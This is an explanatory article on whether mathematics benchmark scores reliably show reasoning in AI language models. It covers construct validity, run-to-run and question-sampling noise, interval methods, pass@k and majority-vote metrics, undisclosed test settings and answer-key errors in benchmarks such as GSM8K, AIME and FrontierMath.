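# How Reliably Do Benchmark Scores Show Mathematical Reasoning in AI Systems?

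## What does a mathematics benchmark score measure, and what is it taken to show?

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The score is usually the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly. AI companies publish accuracies when they launch a model, journalists rank models by them, and many readers take high accuracy as a sign that the model reasons well.

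Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, gives two reasons why mathematics suits this kind of testing: it demands precise step-by-step reasoning, and a program can verify results without subjective judgment or expensive experiments. But on most of the well-known benchmarks, the program verifies only the final answer, and nobody checks the steps.

### From a question to a score

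GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a collection of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, which Skuse reproduces, Ali's school has one class with room for 120 students, and John's school has two classes, each with an eighth of that capacity. The task is to find the combined capacity of the two schools. Each of John's classes holds 120 / 8 = 15 students, so the schools hold 120 + 15 + 15 = 150 students together.

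To put this question to a model, a tester starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a common format: eight examples with their steps written out, followed by the new question. The examples lead the model to write out its own steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. If the model writes three lines of working and ends on 150, a short program extracts the 150 and discards everything before it. The grader, also a short program, compares that number with the answer key and records a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. Because only the final number is graded, a model that made two mistakes that cancelled out would get a 1, while a model that set the problem up perfectly but slipped in the last addition would get a 0.

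The score is the average of these ones and zeros. Take a benchmark with $N$ questions and a model that makes $R$ attempts, or runs, at each. Let $x_{ir}$ be 1 if run $r$ at question $i$ gave the right answer and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} x_{ir}.$$

Testers run a model several times because it can answer the same question differently each time. The model writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a raw score $z$ to every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature. The software then usually samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, while raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to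 be drawn. Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding, the low-temperature limit in which the software always takes the most probable token.

Most leading systems are now reasoning models, which their developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct results, to write long working before answering. Many have an effort setting that controls how long they work, which affects what a published score means. In the results accompanying *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, each figure is the maximum at any effort setting, so a customer who runs the model at a lower setting may get worse results.

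Harder benchmarks use a more elaborate procedure, but its logic is the same. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, lets the model run Python code as it works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* sets a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. After 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message. The submission is a Python function that returns the answer. The prompt also tells the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation does not count towards the score. A correct answer gets one point, and a wrong or missing answer gets none.

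### Four benchmarks and where they stand

GSM8K and FrontierMath are at opposite ends of a range of difficulty, and two tests of high-school competition problems fall between them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley assembled the first, MATH, in 2021. The second, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), is a yearly contest that AI researchers adopted as a benchmark.

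| Benchmark | Size | Level | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 test questions, plus 7,473 for training | School arithmetic, two to eight steps | A number |
| MATH | 12,500 problems | High-school competitions | A number, formula or interval |
| AIME | 15 questions per paper | Harder high-school competition | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| FrontierMath (v2) | 338 problems: 295 in Tiers 1–3, 43 in Tier 4 | Undergraduate to research | A Python object, often a whole number or formula |

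The fewer questions a benchmark has, the more each one affects the score. In a single-run test, one GSM8K question moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one AIME question moves it by almost seven points.

The older tests no longer separate leading models. Skuse reports that GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K, which effectively left the benchmark with little room to measure further improvement. MATH remained useful a little longer. Models scored around 5% when it appeared, and an average computer science PhD student scored about 40%, but by 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%. Even o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did very well on AIME, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post written when the model was new. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include none of these three benchmarks.

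FrontierMath was meant to be a lasting benchmark, with typical problems that take a researcher in the relevant field several hours and harder ones that take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the questions. The model o4-mini solved more questions than the average team, but fewer than all the teams combined.

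Newer models have since far surpassed that result. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88% later that year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors across the benchmark in June. OpenAI's September results for Tier 4 list 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress in AI generally and found that almost everyone, including AI experts, had expected slower progress.

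FrontierMath still ranks these models, but the top score is very close to the maximum. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 Tier 4 problems private, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct out of 41. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, so the ten-point gap between the two models is four problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Stable scores and meaningful scores

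A score can fail as evidence in two ways. It may lack reliability, which is the degree to which repeated tests of the same model give the same result. Or it may be reliable but measure something other than the ability in its name, which is a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to test. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can check directly, and it applies to reasoning for much the same reason.

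A program that looked up each GSM8K question in a copy of the answer key would score 100% every time, so its score would be perfectly reliable. But it could not answer the question about Ali's class if the number of students were changed from 120 to 136.

Real cases are less extreme. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, which contestants sit without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model could get the same AIME score on every test and still fail on problems with the same structure but larger numbers, which language models tend to struggle with. Letting the model run Python mostly removes this weakness, so how well the same questions test the same ability can depend on the model's tools.

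Similarly, a wrong answer on GSM8K could have several causes. The benchmark's creators attribute the difficulty of its questions to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the model also has to do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the model answers with an expression, such as 120 + 2 × (120 ÷ 8), and the scoring program evaluates it. A slip in multiplication would then no longer count as a failure of reasoning.

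The form of the answer also limits what a test can cover. Automatic grading requires a short, definite answer to compare with the key, so AIME and FrontierMath have to leave out questions whose answer is a proof, even though proofs are most of what mathematicians publish. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that competitions with whole-number answers usually require rather different skills from proof-based competitions and from the work of mathematicians. This is one reader's judgment from going through the problems.

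### Three things "mathematical reasoning" can mean

Whether a score is a valid measure of reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. People use the word in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence.

In its most permissive sense, mathematical reasoning means getting new problems right. Testing this requires a correct answer key and questions the model has not met before. The second requirement is hard to meet when the training data covers much of the internet. One way to meet it is to use unsolved problems, because a model cannot reproduce a solution that does not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark built from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They warn, however, that a solution may only recombine known ideas, and that it can take experts some time to tell whether it contains a significant new one.

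A stricter meaning is that the model reaches the answer by valid steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent, human or machine, uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They stress novelty to exclude memorised solutions and imitation of steps the agent has seen before. Their definition therefore includes the permissive one and adds a requirement about how the model reaches the answer. Showing that a model meets this requirement means examining its steps. Software can check every inference if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language. Otherwise people have to check the steps, which takes much longer than the moments a program needs to score all of GSM8K. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October to grade solutions to ten problems for correctness,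 exposition and attribution of earlier work.

*GSM-Symbolic* defines reasoning as a process, but its experiments count final answers. The researchers measure how accuracy changes when they alter the questions, and from that pattern they infer something about the process. Their evidence bears most directly on a third meaning of reasoning, which is giving the same result whenever the underlying problem is the same. Someone who understands why the answer to the deans question is 150 should also be able to solve it with other names and a class of 136.

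Testing for that kind of consistency requires several versions of each question. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied between versions. If the model samples its answers, the tester also needs to run the original question repeatedly, because otherwise random variation could be mistaken for sensitivity to the wording.

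A single model can show reasoning in some of these senses but not in others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes extra attempts by GPT-6 Astra at some of the 68 open problems, with Lean checking every proof. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in two of four. The two successful attempts at the second conjecture produced new results with valid steps, but the other two failed. Budgets and settings varied between attempts, so this is not a clean test of consistency. Still, we would not say that a mathematician who could settle a famous conjecture on every second try was unable to reason. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is consistent and its steps are valid, but it will never solve an unfamiliar problem.

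### Is getting new problems right enough?

One argument for judging AI systems by their answers alone is that universities admit students on examination results without inspecting how they thought, and it would be odd to hold machines to a standard that no human candidate has to meet. A correct answer to an open question is also useful however the machine reached it. Adamczewski and Bloom make roughly this point when they write that success on open problems directly measures what people ultimately want to know, which is whether AI can push forward the frontier of a field. Insisting on a particular kind of process may amount to insisting that machines think the way humans do.

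The opposing case is that newness comes in degrees. A competition question can have new wording and numbers but still be solved by an old method. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this complaint about AIME, where its author found the main idea almost always obvious with enough exposure. The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks. No eighteen-year-old can memorise a hundred thousand worked solutions, so a student who does well in an examination has probably had to think. That inference doesn't automatically apply to a system that has read most of the worked solutions ever published. Bean and colleagues also argue that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. On their view, a model that has memorised partial answers or closely related material can undermine a score even if it never saw the exact question.

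Much of this disagreement is about what the score is meant to show. Fresh problems and a correct answer key are enough to show that a model can solve problems of a certain kind, but not that its next argument can be trusted without checking, because final-answer accuracy doesn't measure whether the steps are valid. This distinction matters much less in practice when an argument can be checked easily and reliably, as with a proof in Lean, but most uses of mathematics have no such check.

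### How often benchmarks define what they test

Readers could more easily choose the right interpretation of a score if benchmark builders stated which ability they meant to test. Bean and colleagues surveyed benchmark papers to find out how often they do. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out plainly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each one, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. The survey covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, not only mathematics, though reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the total.

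Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of the papers offer a widely agreed definition. Evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure appears in 53.4%. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most give little evidence of reliability either. Exact matching, the method that scores the deans question 1 or 0, is used in 81.3% and is the only scoring method in 40.7%.

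These percentages depend on reviewers' judgment, and two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. Still, the 16% figure would have to be very wrong for the true share to be a majority.

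Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K as an example, and it fares better than most benchmarks. Its creators wrote the questions from scratch, said what they were testing and compared models over several runs. But they did not analyze the kinds of errors models make, and prior exposure to the questions has probably raised scores over the years. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they have reservations about readers treating a result about "math problems" as one about "logical reasoning".

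## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, once through the web app and once through its own testing software. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time. It solved four problems in both runs and another four in only one. The score was 13% both times, so the scores alone would not reveal this difference. With different luck, the same model could have solved four or eight problems in a single run.

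### Two sources of chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its builders could have written, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different sample. The model's answers are also a sample, because the software draws tokens at random. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls these two kinds of variation data noise and prediction noise, or, in plainer terms, question noise and run noise.

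The size of each follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model has probability $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right on any one run. The average of $K$ runs at that question then varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$, as it would for $K$ tosses of a biased coin. The probabilities also differ from question to question, with variance $\text{Var}(p)$. By the law of total variance the two contributions add, so the average for a randomly chosen question has variance $\text{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]/K$, where $E$ is the mean over questions. The score averages $N$ independent questions, which divides everything by $N$:

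$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{NK}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this. With a single run per question ($K=1$) the two terms always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$, where $\bar p$ is the model's overall accuracy, so a tester can calculate the total without knowing how it splits. AIME has two papers a year, 30 questions in all. For a model with 90% accuracy the standard error is

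$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 30} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points. Scores typically fall within two standard errors of the true value, which here means a band about 22 points wide.

Extra runs shrink only the second term, run noise, so how much they help depends on the model. If the model has a 90% chance on every question, all the variation is run noise, and 64 runs per question cut the standard error from 5.5 points to 0.7. If it always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest, there is no run noise, and the standard error stays at 5.5 points however many times the test is run. If the variance splits evenly between the two terms, ten runs cut the standard error to 4.1 points, and no number of runs can take it below 3.9.

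Whether question noise matters depends on what the score is used to claim. It doesn't matter when the claim is only about the specific questions on the test. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems, and the 68 Erdős problems described earlier are a similar case. AIME is different because its answers aren't useful in themselves and people quote the score as evidence about competition problems in general, so both terms count.

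### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two models is better, and here the choice of questions does less damage. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation disappears and the ten-point gap means more. In symbols, for models $A$ and $B$,

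$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance term is large when the models tend to miss the same questions, as similar models usually do. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models' scores on each question, which subtracts this term from the variance. An unpaired comparison omits the term and so overstates the noise.

Wang calculates this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, with models near 50% accuracy. With one run per task and no pairing, two models have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Either pairing the results by question or averaging many runs lowers the threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing requires no extra runs if the tester has kept the question-level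 results.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, Wang found that the standard error of a paired, single-run difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Readers can therefore use one model's standard error to judge the gaps in a published table. For example, two models near 90% on AIME have to be about 11 points apart, or more than three questions, before their order means much. Wang also ran models about 1,000 times per question on MATH500, a 500-question selection from MATH. In the differences between models, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the size of the noise from rerunning the test, so averaging several runs made the comparison much more precise.

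With enough runs, the difference between a model that has a 61% chance of answering each question correctly and one that has a 60% chance will be statistically significant, but few people should care about a difference that small.

In the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores that OpenAI published in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36. A sign test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. The best case for GPT-6 Astra is that it solved everything Claude Fable 5.1 solved and four more. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so even then the lead of ten percentage points is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at problems of this kind. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by six problems. If it also solved everything GPT-5.6 Sol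 solved, the probability is about 3%, which would pass the usual 5% threshold.

### Error bars on small tests

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method can fail on tests with few questions, such as 30. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it gives an interval from 79% to 101%. For 30 out of 30, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, as if the model's true accuracy were certain.

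To find less visible failures, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They knew the true accuracy for each test and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results many times, also performed poorly.

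They recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely and updates on the results. After $c$ correct answers out of $N$, the model's accuracy $\theta$ follows a known distribution,

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + c,\; 1 + N - c),$$

and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 27 out of 30 it runs from 74% to 96%. For a perfect 30 it runs from 89% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula from 1927, performed about as well in the simulations and gives nearly the same range for 27 out of 30.

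The flat starting assumption treats a 2026 model as equally likely to score 5% or 95% on AIME, which is unrealistic and pulls the interval down a little. Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping this assumption, and found that the intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better. A more serious limitation is that the simple formula treats every question as independent, so a test with several variants of each question needs errors grouped by question.

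### What happens when researchers repeat the test

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random draws, so each new seed gives the model a fresh attempt at every question. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, which has 40 questions from an easier competition.

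They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The top of that range conflicts with the formula above, which gives a maximum standard deviation of 9.1 points for independent runs on 30 questions, so 15 looks more like the gap between the best and worst seeds. Their later results, with ten seeds, show standard deviations of up to 8.9 points on AIME 2024. Even the lower figures are a problem for anyone relying on one run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the models in the study, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has nearly 17 times as many questions, its standard deviation was 0.3 points.

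Scores also changed with the settings. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures tended to give better accuracy but less stable results. Varying top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points. Reducing the token limit on answers lowered scores because some answers were cut off. Leaving out the prompt format that the developers had used in training also lowered scores.

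More surprisingly, the same model with the same settings differed by up to 8 points on AIME 2024 across five computer clusters. Different chips can add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. This can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and one changed token can alter the rest of the working. But some of the 8-point difference is probably ordinary variation between runs. If each cluster's score averages ten seeds, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points between the highest and lowest of the five.

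Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published claims that reinforcement learning, training that rewards correct answers, had improved small models. The Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from, and none of the improvements was significant. Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.0%, against 52.3% for its starting model. Among the models trained from DeepSeek's small ones, the retest confirmed gains across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR, which improved by about eight points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

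The result for STILL-3 is less clear. The researchers list it among the models with no significant improvement, yet it gained six points on AIME 2024, more than twice the standard error from run noise over ten seeds. On AIME 2025 it gained less than two points. Repeated runs on one set of 30 questions can't show whether a gain would hold on other questions, because they don't measure how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. Testing on a second year's exam can help, although the exams also differ in other ways, such as whether the models had already seen the older questions.

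In the retest, reinforcement learning did raise the scores of models without earlier reasoning training, and training on worked solutions from larger models produced gains that carried over to AIME 2025. The retest is therefore evidence against single-run comparisons on small tests and several specific claims, but not against reinforcement learning in general. The models tested were also far weaker than today's.

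### Are stronger models steadier?

Scores near 100% leave little room for either kind of noise. At 98% accuracy, the single-run standard error on 30 questions is 2.6 points, compared with 9.1 at 50%. Harder tests leave more room for noise because models score further from 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, with a standard error of 3 points, and at 19% on the 48 private problems of Tier 4, with a standard error of 6 points.

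In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 20 open models 80 times on each question, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking models. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two student competitions from 2025, HMMT and BrUMO. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was clearly first on all four, but the order below it was much less certain. When they ranked 11 of the models by average accuracy, the order on BrUMO took an average of 27 runs per question to settle, and the order on HMMT took 44. On AIME 2025, the order could still change after 80 runs.

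They also simulated a 30-question test to see how many runs it takes to separate a model with 60.8% accuracy from one with 62.1%. After 80 runs per question, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took nearly 200 runs per question. Their intervals, which apply the Bayesian method to each question separately, cover only the variation between runs. The intervals can therefore show only that one model is better on these 30 questions, though most people take a ranking to mean more than that.

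Evidence on how settings affect stronger models' scores comes mostly from outside mathematics. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated tests with identical settings varied about as much, so the settings may have had no effect. Scores depended more on which company served the model. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, and these problems were worst for newly released models.

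Computing resources can change the results of tests in which a model works as an agent. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, differed from those on the public leaderboard, and Anthropic traced the difference to memory limits. Its software stopped any task that went over the limit, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system enforced its limits less strictly. A mathematics test that lets the model run Python code could have the same problem.

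### Several attempts at one question

A tester with several runs per question can do more than average them. Suppose a model makes $n$ runs at each question and gets $c_i$ of them right on question $i$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs is correct. To estimate it, imagine picking $k$ of the $n$ runs at random. The chance that all of them are wrong is $\binom{n-c_i}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so

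$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Majority vote, which OpenAI calls consensus, takes the most frequent of the $k$ answers and grades only that:

$$\text{maj@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(\text{the most frequent of } k \text{ answers to question } i \text{ is correct}).$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k to measure consistency. It is the probability that at least a fraction $\tau$ of the $k$ runs is correct:

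$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{\min(k,\,c_i)} \frac{\binom{c_i}{j}\binom{n-c_i}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The inner sum adds up the chances of drawing exactly $j$ correct runs, for each $j$ from the smallest acceptable number upwards. With $\tau = 1$, every run drawn has to be correct. If $\tau$ is so small that one correct run is enough, the formula gives pass@k.

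Two imaginary models show how far these measures can diverge. Model A always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, while Model B has a 50% chance of solving each question.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@16 | 50% | 99.998% |
| At least 8 of 16 runs correct | 50% | 59.8% |
| All 16 runs correct | 50% | 0.0015% |
| Standard deviation between single-run scores on the same 30 questions | 0 points | 9.1 points |

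The entries for Model B are calculated as if each answer were a fair coin toss. The chance of 16 wrong answers in a row is $0.5^{16}$, about one in 65,000, and the chance of 16 right answers is the same.

The table omits majority vote because Model B's score would depend on how much its wrong answers vary. If they are scattered over many values, the right answer gets about eight of the 16 votes and almost always wins, so Model B scores close to 100%. If Model B makes the same mistake every time, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to win, and it scores 50%. Voting can also hide real differences between models. In Wang's example, a model that is right 60% of the time on every question and one that is right 90% of the time both reach 100% with enough votes.

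Which model is better depends on how the answers are used. If Lean can check each proof, a user can run Model B until a proof passes, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A student who asks once and can't check the answer would do better with Model A, but only if they can tell which half of the questions it can do. Otherwise, the two models are equally good for a single question. Guessing can also raise pass@k on tests with a limited range of answers. A program that picked AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would have a pass@1000 of 63%.

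Real models fall between A and B. Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times per question on LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and examination problems in English and Chinese. DeepSeek R1, a leading open model in early 2025, had 81.1% accuracy under greedy decoding. It got at least half of 16 runs right on 83.6% of questions and all 16 right on 69.5%. On most of the questions it could do, it was right every time, much like Model A. OpenAI's o1-mini was less steady, with 74.1% accuracy but only 48.3% of questions right in all 16 runs. On a set of 45 AIME 2024 problems, o1-mini's accuracy was 60.3%, but it got only 15.6% right in all 16 runs.

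These figures are now out of date, and a 2026 model would probably score close to 100% on every measure for the same questions. The gap reappears on problems that a model can only just solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on Tier 4, with a pass@10 of 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version, got the same score in its main test. A chart that mixed the two kinds of score would make the models look equally capable.

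### One model, 32% and 11%

OpenAI's o3-mini is the best-known example of how much undisclosed settings can change a mathematics score. In its launch announcement of 31 January, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt at high effort with a Python tool, and described the numbers as provisional. Epoch AI later tested the released model, also at high effort and with Python, and the model scored 11%.

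Chance can't explain a gap of 21 points on a test of this size, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's test, offers three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. It may have allowed more computing time per problem. Or it may have used the 180 problems in an earlier version of FrontierMath rather than the 290 in Epoch AI's test.

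The choice of problems could account for only part of the gap. A score of 11% on 290 problems is about 32 correct answers. Even if all of those were among OpenAI's 180 problems, the score on that set would be 18%, far below OpenAI's 32%. Most of the rest presumably comes from the scaffold and the computing time. Epoch AI staff who read the working from the high-scoring test found it extremely long, with the model catching many of its own errors. So o3-mini may well have been able to score 32% with enough resources, but users of the released model had no known way to get that performance.

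Similarly, OpenAI reported a score of 25% for the larger o3 in December 2024. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported the following April that Epoch AI's test had produced a lower score.

Smaller differences of this kind are common. The o3-mini announcement has an AIME chart that shows single-run accuracy with the result of a 64-run majority vote shaded above it, and anyone who copies the top of the shaded bar is reporting a score that took 64 times as much work as a single run. In OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, o3 with Python gets 98.4% on AIME 2025 in single runs and 100% by majority vote over eight, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare these results with those of models without tools. OpenAI later began publishing the maximum score over all effort settings, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. This also makes the published score more likely to be a lucky one, because it is the highest of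 several noisy scores.

Settings also change over time under the same benchmark name. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old one, and it retested only some recent, high-scoring models. It also had to decide how to score some models when connections failed. With Gemini 3 Pro, the connection still failed on three of the 48 Tier 4 problems after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. This could have lowered the model's score by up to six points, as much as its standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that Anthropic averaged 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Changing the number of trials doesn't bias the average, but using fewer leaves more noise in it.

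### What a report of a score should state

Cost is one reason testers seldom repeat a test as often as the statistics would suggest. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a single test of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, at up to $2,829. Ten repeats would cost more than $28,000 for one line in a table. Hochlehnert and colleagues nonetheless recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks as small as AIME. Writing down the settings costs almost nothing, and a reader who wants to compare two scores needs these:

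- the exact model version, its effort setting and the company or hardware that ran it
- the benchmark version and the number of questions, including any left out
- the full prompt, with any worked examples
- the tools and scaffold
- the token and time limits, and what happens when the model reaches them
- the temperature and top_p, where the tester can set them
- the number of runs per question, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote, pass@k or the best of several settings
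- the treatment of failed connections and unfinished answers
- the method of extracting and grading answers
- the standard error or interval, and whether it covers question noise, run noise or both
- the result of every run at every question, or at least the number of correct runs for each

Question-level results let other people make paired comparisons with models the original tester never considered. If the benchmark is private, the tester can identify each question by a code number and publish the results without revealing the problems.

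Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a good example of disclosure. It gives the full prompt, the token limits, the 30-second limit on each piece of Python code and the version number of every mathematics library the model can use. A dated list records how many problems Epoch AI corrected or removed in June 2026, and the older page is still online, so readers can tell which scores belong to which version.

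## How often is the question, the answer key or the grader wrong?

Repeating a test can't expose a wrong entry in the answer key, because a correct answer to that question loses the point in every run. Nor can it expose a missing diagram or a grader that rejects 1/2 when the key has 0.5. Epoch AI's 2026 audit of FrontierMath found that such errors can be very common even on a test that experts wrote and checked.

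### The FrontierMath audit

Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. By then Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

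In January 2026, Epoch AI also found a faulty grader on one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement on another. It regraded the old answers to the first and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. A public problem also had a mistake in its statement, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

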